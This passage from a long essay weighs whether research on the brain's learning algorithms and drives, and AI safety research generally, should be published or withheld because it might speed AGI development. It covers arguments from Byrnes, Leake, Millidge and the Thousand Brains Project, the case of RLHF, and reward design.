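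They also disagree about how much the safe research can achieve. Benson-Tilsen accepts that studying reward functions is probably safe and worth someone's time, but he expects it to fail, partly because it is safe. He argues that researchers cannot know what goals an AGI will end up with unless they understand how its values hold up as it learns and changes itself, which requires studying how intelligence works. Byrnes replies that parents do not need such a theory before they leave the world to their children. Benson-Tilsen answers that we can trust our children to have human values because they are human, whereas an AGI's designers would be starting from nothing.

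This disagreement comes from different views of what delay is for. Benson-Tilsen wants time to produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive, mainly by genetic methods, and hopes they could handle AGI. He thinks treaties, academic norms and social stigma could hold back research considerably, though not forever. Byrnes thinks this is extremely unlikely. He notes that many researchers developing new kinds of AI sincerely believe their work makes AI safer, so a campaign against today's language models could end up winning support for those researchers.

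### Leake's appeal for silence

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (May 2024), Tamsin Leake urged people to share ideas and results about AI, including alignment research, only in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. Leake co-founded Orthogonal, an organisation that studies agent foundations, the basic theory of systems that pursue goals.

Leake's reason is that far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and they have far more money and equipment. Alignment is also the harder problem, and a design for an aligned superintelligence needs only a few changes to produce an unaligned one. A published idea is therefore likely to help the larger group more. She wants researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, not just whether it helps alignment. She rejects the excuse that an idea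 is already public, because repeating it can bring it to more people's attention.

Even though AI engineers outnumber safety researchers, publishing a finding could still be worthwhile if it is a small convenience to thousands of engineers and essential to a dozen safety researchers. The engineers are also more likely to discover it independently, in which case withholding it would delay them little. Leake also acknowledges that no system exists for sharing such research privately, which leaves a practical gap in her plan. Until there is such a system, she suggests that people keep their ideas to themselves or find something else to do.

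Several readers objected. Leo Gao, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that it is hard to think of anything that helps capabilities much, and harder to persuade anyone to use it. AI researchers hear more ideas than they can try and don't know which are correct, so they ignore most that come without strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone they respect. Another reader agreed, and suggested reconsidering publication when someone has found a trick that improves training and confirmed it by experiment.

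Gao's point is more reassuring about speculative theories than about partial emulations. AI companies might well overlook a theory of the cortex on a blog, but they would find it harder to overlook an emulation that learned a task better than their own models, because the program itself would be the evidence.

Another critic asked where Leake would draw the line. He wrote that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that people do not think well under "paranoid secrecy". He asked whether scientists who model primate vision should stop publishing too, and whether Alan Turing should have kept quiet about computers. Benson-Tilsen's narrower proposal partly avoids this problem because it covers research that would make the brain's algorithms available and excludes most neuroscience.

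### Did AI safety research speed up AI?

Benson-Tilsen partly bases his prediction about brain research on the history of AI safety. By his account, safety researchers who worked publicly on the ideas that lead to AGI accelerated capabilities without solving alignment, while those who avoided such ideas did not solve it either. He co-wrote a paper on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them, and now thinks the group probably should not have published it.

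The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs from an AI, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the AI further. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. The researchers hoped the method would help people give AI systems the goals they intended.

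The method also made language models much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings), to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year, and the chatbot's success drew a lot of investment into AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where Leake posted her appeal, thinks that research on making AI do what its users want in the short term makes the world slightly worse. He expects companies to use it mostly to develop dangerous systems faster.

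Nearly everyone agrees that the method improved products, but people disagree about what would have happened without it. Christiano argued in 2023 that its effect on the pace of AI was probably modest, because developers had other ways to make their models useful, such as training them on examples of good answers. He also warned that leaving models hard to use would hide their abilities, which might then emerge more suddenly later. The case is good evidence that safety research can become a commercial tool, but nobody can rerun the history of ChatGPT without the method, so it is poor evidence of how much that research sped up AI.

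A smaller example is the work of ARC Evals, a group that tested whether AI models could act on their own. Its tests of GPT-4 may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps. But other programmers were already building similar tools, and one safety researcher guessed that the tests made no more than a few weeks' difference. Christiano, who founded the group's parent organisation, argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that publishing what AI can do significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts investment.

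AI companies may regard alignment and capabilities research as hard to separate. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, suspects that they have a store of alignment results they can never publish because the results would reveal too much about how they train their models. This is a guess about private research, but it fits Benson-Tilsen's claim that understanding an AI well enough to align it also helps people improve it.

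The comparison between human feedback and brain research is imperfect. Companies could adopt human feedback quickly because its inventors were working on the same kind of AI inside the same companies, whereas someone would first have to turn a discovery about the cortex into software. Benson-Tilsen's own impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, which he attributes to how little neuroscientists have worked out. If he is right, the past record does not establish either that the next discovery will be harmless or that companies will exploit it.

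Research on training AI with human feedback is a harder case for Byrnes. It addressed where an AI's reward should come from, which he considers safe to publish, yet it helped companies build better products. He could reply that it only made existing abilities easier to use, and that those abilities came from earlier training on text. But more useful products bring in more money, and companies spend much of that money on building more powerful models.

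## The case for open publication

People who want to publish what they learn about the brain usually rely on one of three claims. Some say publication is harmless because the findings would not help anyone build dangerous AI. Others accept that publication could do harm but expect the same findings to come out anyway. The most ambitious claim is that open publication leads to a safer outcome than secrecy would. A person can believe one of these claims without the others, and each needs different evidence.

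### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project is a nonprofit that grew out of Numenta, the company where Jeff Hawkins developed his theory of the cortex. It is building a program called Monty. Monty's basic unit, the learning module, imitates a cortical column, a small patch of tissue that Hawkins thinks repeats throughout the cortex. Each module can learn a model of a whole object by relating what it senses to locations in space, and it learns quickly by strengthening associations, much as neurons seem to. The modules exchange messages in a common format, so engineers can combine many of them. In Byrnes's terms, this is research on the learning subsystem, a kind of research he would prefer people not do.

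Numenta released the project's code in November 2024 under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software. It also pledged not to enforce its patents against people who use the approach. AIwire (2025) carried the announcement that the project would become independent of Numenta, partly to build a worldwide research community. The team also publishes its research meetings.

In January 2026 "ash", a newcomer to the project's forum, raised concerns about where this might lead. Viviane Clay answered for the team in a thread now titled *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect a powerful technology to stay with one well-meaning owner, because people who want to do harm will find a way to get it. Since she regards keeping it from them as "a hopeless battle", she would rather let everyone understand it, so that more people can look for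 its risks and develop defences.

For Clay, openness means releasing the source code and training data as well as the finished model, which lets outsiders reproduce the team's results and find faults in them. The team publishes its meetings well ahead of Monty's progress so that other researchers can respond to ideas early and policymakers have time to prepare. Clay also says that people can see how Monty, in its current form, reaches a conclusion, and that this makes it easier to add safeguards.

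The patents are meant to stop anyone from monopolising the technology. The team will keep patenting its discoveries and placing them under the pledge, because Clay thinks patents help protect open-source projects from legal attack. She fears that centralised control could lead to a dystopian future and sees no guarantee that a few owners would behave better than many.

These arguments are good on monopoly and reasonable on deliberate misuse, but they apply less to accidents. An AGI that does not care whether people live or die is dangerous whoever runs it, and wide access increases the number of groups that could build one by mistake. Outside scrutiny would have to find the problem before any of those groups built a system powerful enough for it to matter. Clay also sees an advantage in Monty not needing a prohibitive amount of computing power, but Byrnes thinks the same property would make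 brain-like AGI harder for governments to track.

### Who benefits from an open release

Ash replied that people had made this case many times in the past decade, and that it had not worked out as they hoped. Ash said the organisations with the most resources had been the main users of open face recognition software and language models. Criminals had used voice and video deepfakes for new kinds of scam, and image generators had ended careers that people had spent years training for. Ash expected robots to be worse, because hardly anyone has access to a production line, while anyone can rent a powerful server by the hour.

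Clay conceded that many uses of Monty would require robots that most people cannot get, and that open source does not solve every problem. But she did not think anyone could prevent progress, because the brain is already a working blueprint for an intelligent machine and someone will eventually copy it. She added that Monty is nowhere near replacing anyone's job, so society has time to adapt.

The project's own progress reports support her on that last point. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), which reviews the first three months of the year, lists achievements including 197 merged code changes, a tidier interface between Monty and its surroundings, and a prototype that works with a physics simulator. This is still early engineering. But the argument that there is plenty of time holds only while Monty is weak. If it became dangerous, the team could stop publishing but could not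 recall the copies people already had.

Another forum member suggested that the founders of an open project can steer it without controlling it. The member had co-founded a modification of the video game *Arma 3* in 2013 and released all the code. More than a hundred communities ran their own versions, and some made changes that spoiled the game for players. The member began bundling corrections with new features that the communities wanted. Most communities accepted the corrections, but a minority refused.

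Ash thought the comparison failed because the stakes were so different. Even if the open-source community restrained itself, outsiders looking for a competitive advantage would not. The minority matters much more here than in a game, because a single group that rejected a safety correction could cause a disaster. The thread also produced a compromise in which a team could publish evidence that its model works but withhold the model until somebody else built a similar one and started to profit from it.

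### Millidge's argument against secrecy

The Thousand Brains Project develops AI and has its own reasons to want users and contributors. Beren Millidge came to a similar view from inside AI safety, where he had worked at the company Conjecture. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he says he once thought it was important to keep hazardous ideas secret, but changed his mind after seeing what happened when people tried.

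He does not oppose all secrecy. If someone discovers a completely new technique that makes AI training a hundred times faster, he thinks they should generally keep it to themselves. But he would let people call an idea an information hazard only if they had strong experimental evidence that it met four conditions:

- it advances capabilities substantially, by more than the typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference;
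- it works on real machine learning systems at scale;
- the machine learning community does not already know about it;
- it has no implications for safety and is purely a capability insight.

Millidge's main objection to secrecy is that it keeps researchers from finding out when they are wrong. Someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to discuss will probably not test it, and may not even search the literature to see whether it is new. He says people often told him about supposedly dangerous ideas that had been public for years, with very mixed evidence that they worked. Even if an idea is missing from the literature, several doctoral students may have tried it, failed, and been unable to publish the negative result.

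He also thinks secrecy rewards exaggeration. A researcher who claims to have a dangerous idea looks both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and leaders can justify decisions with reasons they say they cannot share. In the worst case, they can use secrecy rules against whistleblowers.

#### Why alignment might need more openness than capabilities

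Millidge expects alignment to take a large number of people building on each other's work, as most science does. Capabilities researchers already work this way. There are more of them, they share results freely, and they can quickly test their ideas by experiment. If alignment researchers share their best ideas only within a small trusted circle, they will fall further behind. He therefore thinks alignment research needs fewer barriers to sharing than capabilities research to catch up.

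A trusted circle would also exclude most of the people who might solve the problem. Millidge imagines that after the image-recognition program AlexNet showed what deep neural networks could do in 2012, the experts of the day had kept all later advances to themselves. That would have shut out almost everyone who has since contributed to the field, and progress would have been far slower.

Leake wants researchers to keep their ideas private because capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers, but Millidge thinks capabilities researchers have probably tried those ideas already. Millidge's argument is most convincing for ideas close to mainstream machine learning, where thousands of engineers search for improvements every day. It is weaker for a theory of the cortex, because few of those engineers would know how to look for one.

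Millidge's requirement that an idea should already work at scale also fits neuroscience poorly. One critic compared today's AI systems to aeroplanes and a future AI built on different principles to a rocket. Rocket fuel is essential for a rocket but doesn't improve an aeroplane. Similarly, a correct account of one part of the cortex might not produce an impressive program until researchers understood the other parts. Millidge's rule would therefore let people publish every part except the one that finally made the system work.

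#### Whether a few ideas matter most

Other critics disputed Millidge's picture of science. In *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that most progress comes from a few exceptional ideas, such as quantum mechanics, general relativity, and the use of a simple training procedure on very deep neural networks. A small group can produce such an idea, and the remaining work of developing its consequences, which may involve thousands of people, is fairly straightforward. If the group keeps the idea to itself, everyone else may be stuck.

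If the cortex's learning algorithm is as simple as Byrnes expects, it could be just such an idea.

The readers tested the argument on two inventions from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Claude Shannon's theory of information established that every communication channel has a single capacity, measurable in bits, whatever kind of message it carries. According to his admirers in the discussion, almost nobody else had noticed the problem. The inventors of the transistor, by contrast, worried that a university laboratory would beat them to the patent, so secrecy would have accomplished little for the transistor, though it might have accomplished a lot for information theory.

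Even Shannon's case is disputed. A sceptic pointed out that Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, and that methods for correcting errors in digital messages became useful only when digital computers arrived in the 1940s. He thought someone else would soon have found them without Shannon. A defender replied that Richard Hamming, who invented the first efficient method in 1950, had shared an office with Shannon.

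Research on the cortex partly resembles both inventions. As with the transistor, many laboratories know the question is important, but the answer may depend on a way of thinking about it that nobody has tried. These similarities don't establish how soon someone else would find that answer.

Another reader thought the critics underestimated how much work it takes to put a theory into practice. People made steel long before anyone could explain why their methods worked, and deep learning improved largely because engineers added computing power and data. On this view, a published theory of the cortex would still leave years of engineering to do. That delay would make publication less dangerous and give safety researchers some warning.

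### The scientific and medical case

Many neuroscientists would be pleased if their work made AI more capable. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) called for large investments in brain research "to accelerate progress in AI". NeuroAI is their name for research that connects neuroscience and AI. The paper's 27 authors include Hawkins, LeCun and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

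They proposed a goal they call the embodied Turing test. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge mistakes it for a person in conversation. An artificial animal would pass the new version if its behaviour were indistinguishable from that of the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The researchers would start with simple creatures such as worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. They argue that once a machine can match an animal's ability to perceive and move, the remaining step to human-level intelligence will be much smaller.

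Openness is central to this plan. Zador and colleagues want a shared computing platform, common standards and a new generation of scientists trained in both neuroscience and AI. They suggest that poor contact between the two fields may explain why decades passed between David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the visual system and the modern use of neural networks inspired by them. They regard that delay as a waste, though someone worried about neuroscience advancing AI capabilities might welcome it.

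The campaign continued in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation brought about seventy researchers and programme managers together for a workshop that led to a longer plan. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, say that AI still struggles with the physical world, stops learning once its training ends, and uses too much energy and data. They hope the brain will suggest remedies for all three. They also complain that important biological insights "lie dormant for years" because the people who could use them do not understand their significance.

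Like Clay, they worry about concentrated power. Only a few companies can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading language model, but many more people could train an AI that learned as efficiently as a brain. Their discussion of ethics covers liability, the manipulation of users, and the difficulty of certifying a machine that keeps learning. They want researchers to set norms now, while the field is small. But the plan is mostly to find capability insights and spread them quickly.

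#### Treating disease

The same knowledge could help patients. The neurons that die in Parkinson's disease supply dopamine to the striatum, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem. Dopamine affects movement and also carries signals that control when connections in the striatum change. A scientist studying what the disease does to these circuits may therefore learn something about the brain's learning rules, even if she has no interest in AI.

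In the 2026 plan, Zador and colleagues hope to have a computer model of a primate brain within about ten years, and think a simplified version might help treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. Later, they want implants that can record brain activity, interpret it and stimulate the brain in real time. They also expect energy-efficient chips to improve prosthetic limbs and wearable health monitors.

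Past experience suggests that such benefits will come slowly. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) compares the past decade of neuroscience with predictions that leading scientists made in 2014. Researchers now have better brain atlases, tools and models, but Mineault concludes that turning discoveries into treatments "continues to be hard".

The medical case is therefore a stronger argument against stopping research than against withholding a particular result. If everyone gave up studying the brain's learning algorithms, medicine would lose discoveries that nobody can predict. A safety researcher who keeps quiet about an idea for a cortical learning rule does much less harm to patients, because her idea is a long way from a treatment and doctors would need experimental evidence before using it.

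### What evidence would support each claim

To show that publication is harmless, its defenders would need evidence that AI developers do not use findings about the brain, or that programs based on those findings perform no better than existing ones. Monty's code has been public since 2024 without any disaster, but this is weak evidence because Monty is unfinished. Opinions about the wider field are mixed. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026), the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, describes how the two fields have grown apart, though the article suggests that discoveries about the brain may still be useful to AI in the long term. A citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found that the connection is real and growing. Citations show that researchers know about each other's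 work, but not how much that work improved any AI system.

Supporters of NeuroAI ask for public money on the grounds that brain research will transform AI, so they are in a poor position to reassure safety researchers that it will make no difference.

The claim that publication is *harmful but unavoidable* depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. The best evidence for it would be cases where several groups independently made the same kind of discovery within a few months of each other. As Clay observes, everyone has a brain to copy, so eventual discovery is likely, but it could still take another thirty years, and safety researchers could do a lot in that time. Even if the delay would be short, and silence would therefore achieve little, that isn't a positive reason to publish first.

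To show that publication makes the outcome safer, its defenders would need examples of outsiders finding a dangerous flaw in a published brain-like system and its developers fixing it in time. Examples of governments acting on an early warning, or of alignment researchers solving a problem using a published account of how the cortex learns, would also help. These gains would have to outweigh whatever the same publications contributed to capabilities. So far, the Thousand Brains Project has mostly offered hopes rather than examples. Clay expects safety researchers to contribute more as Monty improves, so much of the scrutiny would come after the code had spread.

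The claim is easier to defend for research on the brain's drives. *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) recommends that AI safety researchers learn from how a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. If developers adopted that idea and it made their systems easier to control, that would be good evidence that publishing neuroscience can improve safety. But Byrnes already supports publishing that kind of research, so this evidence would not show that anyone should publish the learning algorithms too.

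## Can the brain's drives be studied without advancing its learning algorithms?

Byrnes's policy depends on his claim that how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding are more or less independent questions. His example in *Conclusion* is a laboratory that uses only cheese and electric shocks to study learning in rats.

The cheese example shows that people can study learning without understanding rewards, which is only half of what he needs. Publishing safely on drives also requires that people can study rewards without finding out much about learning. The example doesn't show this, because the experimenter never asks why rats like cheese.

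### The reward in a learning rule

Machine learning makes a better case for the separation. In Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, a program keeps a number, Q, for every action it could take in every situation. The number estimates how much reward the program will eventually collect if it takes that action. After each action, the program corrects its estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

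| Term | Meaning | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| r | The reward the program has just received | Reward function |
| Q | Its estimate for the action it has just taken | Learning algorithm |
| max Q′ | Its highest estimate among the actions it could take next | Learning algorithm |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count | Learning algorithm, though patience could count as part of what an animal wants |
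| α | The learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate | Learning algorithm |

Suppose that Q is 2, the best next estimate is 3, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. If the reward r is 1, the term in brackets is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7, and the program raises Q to 2.17. If r is −1, the term is −0.3, and Q falls to 1.97. Only r differs between the two cases, and someone could write at length about how to calculate it without discussing the rest of the update rule.

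Byrnes gives a starker example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swapped the two numbers, the same program would get better at losing. Trained on the board game Reversi, it would become superhuman at a version of the game where the aim is to lose.

The reward and the learning rule can be separate lines of code, but the reward can still affect how quickly a program learns. The learning rule also doesn't specify how to calculate the reward. A chess program can calculate it from the board, whereas the pleasure a woman takes in making a friend laugh depends on her knowing who her friends are, which she had to learn.

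### How sharply the brain itself divides

A programmer can keep the reward function in a separate file from the learning algorithm, but evolution had no reason to separate the two so neatly in the brain. Some of the best evidence on how separate they are comes from maps of cell types. Several teams have measured which genes are active in individual cells across the whole mouse brain, and have sorted its neurons into thousands of types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the number of types in each region with the number of neurons there.

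The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but largely reuse the same types, while most of the small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Chen and Macosko describe this with a power law, in which the number of types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to an exponent. The exponent is below one in the learning subsystem and above one in the steering subsystem. If the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2, to use invented values, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

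They attribute the difference to what each subsystem does. A learning region can grow by copying a unit that already works, much as engineers add layers to a neural network. The steering subsystem needs a separate circuit for each job. Even swallowing requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while monitoring breathing to keep food out of the airway.

Research on such circuits often has little to do with learning. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness. Stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair or shame in a few human patients. Scientists can find the cells responsible for such feelings without a theory of the cortex.

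However, the boundary is blurred in several places. The thalamus, a relay station, is part of one of the brain areas with the most diverse cell types, yet Byrnes groups it with the learning regions. The learning regions also vary somewhat from place to place, which Chen and Macosko interpret as evolution adjusting the learning algorithm's settings.

Steering regions change with experience too. Puberty, body fat and social dominance can alter the strength of an animal's drives. Chen and Macosko compare this to updating a variable in a program rather than retraining a network. But a study they cite, Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020), traced such a change to long-term potentiation in the hypothalamus. Long-term potentiation is a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, which scientists have studied mainly as a mechanism of memory. A researcher trying to explain an innate drive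 can therefore end up studying how neurons learn.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* does not independently confirm Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko thank him in the acknowledgements for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for helping during the writing. But the pattern in the cells does not depend on him. Hongkui Zeng, whose team made a separate atlas of the mouse brain, said in The Scientist's *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain* that her group had expected other regions to resemble the cortex and was surprised by how different they were.

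Counting cell types shows roughly how much of a region evolution wired in advance, but not which research is safe. The anatomy is misleading in one important case, because the brain's best-known teaching signals come from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, a region that is supposedly safer to study.

### Dopamine neurons and other junctions

The bracketed term in the Q-learning rule, r + γ max Q′ − Q, is the prediction error. It is positive when an outcome is better than predicted and negative when it is worse. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error, so a recording from one of them mixes the reward with the animal's expectations. To isolate the reward, a researcher has to work out what the animal expected, which requires studying learning.

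In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes names three junctions of this kind. The ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta contain dopamine neurons that send signals to the striatum and other learning regions. The inferior olive, lower in the brainstem, sends signals to the cerebellum that many neuroscientists think are error signals. Neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms already study these areas, so a finding there is more likely to be useful to AI developers than one from elsewhere in the steering subsystem.

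The layout of these signals could be informative even if nobody knew how the learning regions used them. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Asterisk, and each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain. This might lead an engineer to train different parts of a network on different signals.

Byrnes accepts that the steering subsystem may help set up the learner. In *Two subsystems*, he says it sends rewards, error signals and settings to particular parts of the learning subsystem. He regards these signals as part of how the brain implements its learning architecture, and thinks an AGI might need some of them. He covers this in one paragraph, which he calls unhelpfully vague.

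The best solution is to study what happens before the signal reaches a junction. For example, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. A researcher could trace what switches these neurons on without studying what dopamine does in the striatum. Learning researchers have also concentrated on the junctions for decades, so a newcomer mainly interested in loneliness would be unlikely to notice something they had missed.

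This should be enough for most research on individual drives. It is less satisfactory for writing a complete reward function, which requires knowing what signal finally reaches the learner and whether different parts of the learner receive different signals.

### Attaching a drive to something learned

In Byrnes's solution to the symbol grounding problem, circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn which thoughts tend to accompany an innate reaction. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the essay in Asterisk, runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), he explained how these circuits might learn. After a spider makes someone flinch, a Thought Assessor compares the flinch with what her cortex represented milliseconds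 to seconds earlier. It keeps its connections from neurons that help it predict the flinch and weakens the others.

Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of circuits that predict such things as goosebumps, crying or the taste of salt. This theory of drives is also a theory of what the brain learns to predict, which signal trains each prediction, and when.

Songbirds show how hard it can be to describe a reward without describing what an animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that the bird's dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal, so the bird stops correcting itself. The reward depends on comparing the song with a memory, so a scientist could not explain what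 the bird finds rewarding without describing that memory.

A defender of drive research could reply that the theory needs learned concepts but need not explain how the cortex formed them. A Thought Assessor only has to find a pattern in the cortex that goes with a particular reaction. AI researchers already do something similar when they train a simple classifier to detect a concept inside a neural network. Byrnes suggests in *Conclusion* that people might find concepts inside an AGI with supervised learning (training on correct answers) or even simple correlation. An AI company would learn little from hearing that the brain does this too.

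The reply works well for a sketch like Byrnes's, but less well for the experiments that would test it. To find out whether a rat's amygdala contains Thought Assessors, someone would have to measure which connections change, how fast, and in response to what, and those measurements would be data about a real learning rule. It would probably not be the rule the cortex uses to build its model of the world, which is the one Byrnes most wants to leave alone, but nobody knows how much the two rules have in common.

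Some innate signals help the brain form a concept, as well as attaching to it. Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which starts with a simple ability to detect when one object makes another move. The model labels whatever starts the movement as a hand. It then uses an innate face detector to find the eyes, and learns where people are looking on the assumption that they tend to look at hands. If infants learn this way, research on their innate biases could show engineers how to teach a machine about people from less data.

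### Drives that speed up learning

A program following a path with 20 forks illustrates how much a reward can help a fixed learning algorithm. At each fork the program can go left or right, and a wrong turn sends it back to the start. If it gets a reward only at the finish, it learns nothing until it gets there by luck. It has a one-in-two chance at each fork, so a random attempt succeeds about once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, tries.

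Now suppose that a programmer adds a small reward for every correct turn. The program has only 40 turns to test, two at each fork. If it keeps the rewarded turns and never repeats the unrewarded ones, it will make at most one mistake per fork and finish by its 21st attempt. Before the change, it needed on average about 50,000 times as many attempts.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes the same practice in real projects. The reward that matches a designer's true goal is often 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This is hard to learn from, so experts replace it with a reward that gives more frequent feedback.

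The programmer in the example had to know the right turns to reward them. A curiosity drive would not require that knowledge, because it rewards a program for reaching places it has not seen, and on this path only correct turns lead to them.

#### Experiments with curiosity and other internal rewards

The classic test of curiosity is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained a program with an extra reward for unfamiliar screens. It averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the extra reward and 4,753 for an average human player.

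Dai and colleagues (2025) have since tried the idea on language models in *CDE*. They trained models on mathematics problems with the usual reward for correct answers, plus a bonus when a model had given its own answer a low probability or when several estimates of the likely reward differed. The bonus raised scores by about three points on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students.

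In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and rewarded it only for confidence in its own answers. It did about as well in mathematics as a model rewarded for correct answers. On a code-writing test, its score rose by 65%, while the other model's did not improve.

Santaniello and colleagues (2025) also tried to get a reward signal from people's brains. They used light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brains of 25 people following AI agents through three tasks, including a robot picking up objects and the game *Flappy Bird*. They then used classifiers to estimate the agent's performance from the recordings. The average F1 score was 67% with two performance categories and 46% with three, where F1 is a measure of accuracy and 100% is perfect. The signal was noisy, but the researchers did not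 need to know how the hypothalamus works to obtain it.

These experiments confirm that a better reward can make a system more capable while its learning algorithm stays much the same. They also weaken the case for keeping research on curiosity secret, because the engineers who invented these bonuses did not need a map of the brain's drives.

#### Byrnes's reply

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes separates the drives that an AGI might need to become intelligent from other human drives. The first group includes curiosity and perhaps an instinct to pay attention to people, language and technology. He suggests that without such an instinct, a curious program might spend forever finding patterns in cloud shapes. He puts compassion, guilt, disgust and the fear of spiders in the second group.

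He thinks developers can supply the first group without much help from neuroscience. Machine learning already has a substantial literature on curiosity, and a program that recognises human speech could provide the signal for attending to language. Curiosity may also be needed only at the start. An AGI that already knows a lot and wants to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that this works.

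Byrnes argues that intelligence does not require ordinary social instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths can understand science and carry out elaborate plans. People with autism and people with schizophrenia are also generally intelligent, and he thinks their social instincts differ from the usual ones in other ways. If developers can build AGI without a particular social instinct, explaining that instinct should not bring AGI much closer.

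Byrnes's argument shows that particular social instincts are unnecessary, but they could still speed up learning. He acknowledges that even sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. An instinct that saved a child a year of trial and error could be valuable to an AI company, even if a child without it eventually caught up.

### Marblestone's argument about cost functions

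Marblestone credits rewards with much more of human intelligence than Byrnes does. In his Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but have explored training signals much less, and he expects neuroscience to be most surprising there.

AI researchers usually train models on a mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution instead built many specialised cost functions, which are rules that score how badly a system is doing. Different ones would train different parts of the cortex, and some would switch on only at a certain age. Together they would form a curriculum of what an animal needs to know. Play and exploration, for example, feel rewarding long before the skills they develop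 become useful.

Marblestone told Patel that this was a "personal hunch". Patel added an argument from the size of the genome, which holds about 3 gigabytes of information, only part of it relevant to the brain. That is far too little to store a trained cortex, but a reward function can be one line of code, and a thousand such lines would fit easily. Marblestone agreed, and leaned towards the view that a mouse's cortex already had much of the potential of a human one. On that view, human evolution added more cortex and social instincts that made better use of it.

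The genome argument does not favour rewards over learning rules, because a compact learning algorithm would fit as well. Byrnes, in *My AGI safety research*, locates the "secret sauce" of human intelligence in a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. As evidence of the learner's importance, he compares the telencephalon's share of the brain across animals. This region, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. The comparison fits his view but does not rule out Marblestone's, because better rewards could have made a larger learner worth having.

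Humans also learn quickly for reasons unrelated to the brain's drives or its learning algorithms. Byrnes had contrasted the week or so a person needs to learn to drive with the 15 years and $5 billion that engineers spent teaching a computer. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that a learner driver already has years of experience of the world, and that people have spent more than a century redesigning roads and cars for human drivers. The reader accepted that rewards affect how much data a learner needs, but doubted that they were the main reason for this gap.

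#### Would it make drives dangerous to study?

If Marblestone is right, some research on the steering subsystem is capabilities research. Byrnes's policy would encourage scientists to publish a paper showing which innate signals train a child's visual system, and in what order, but that paper might be more useful to an AI company than another paper on synapses.

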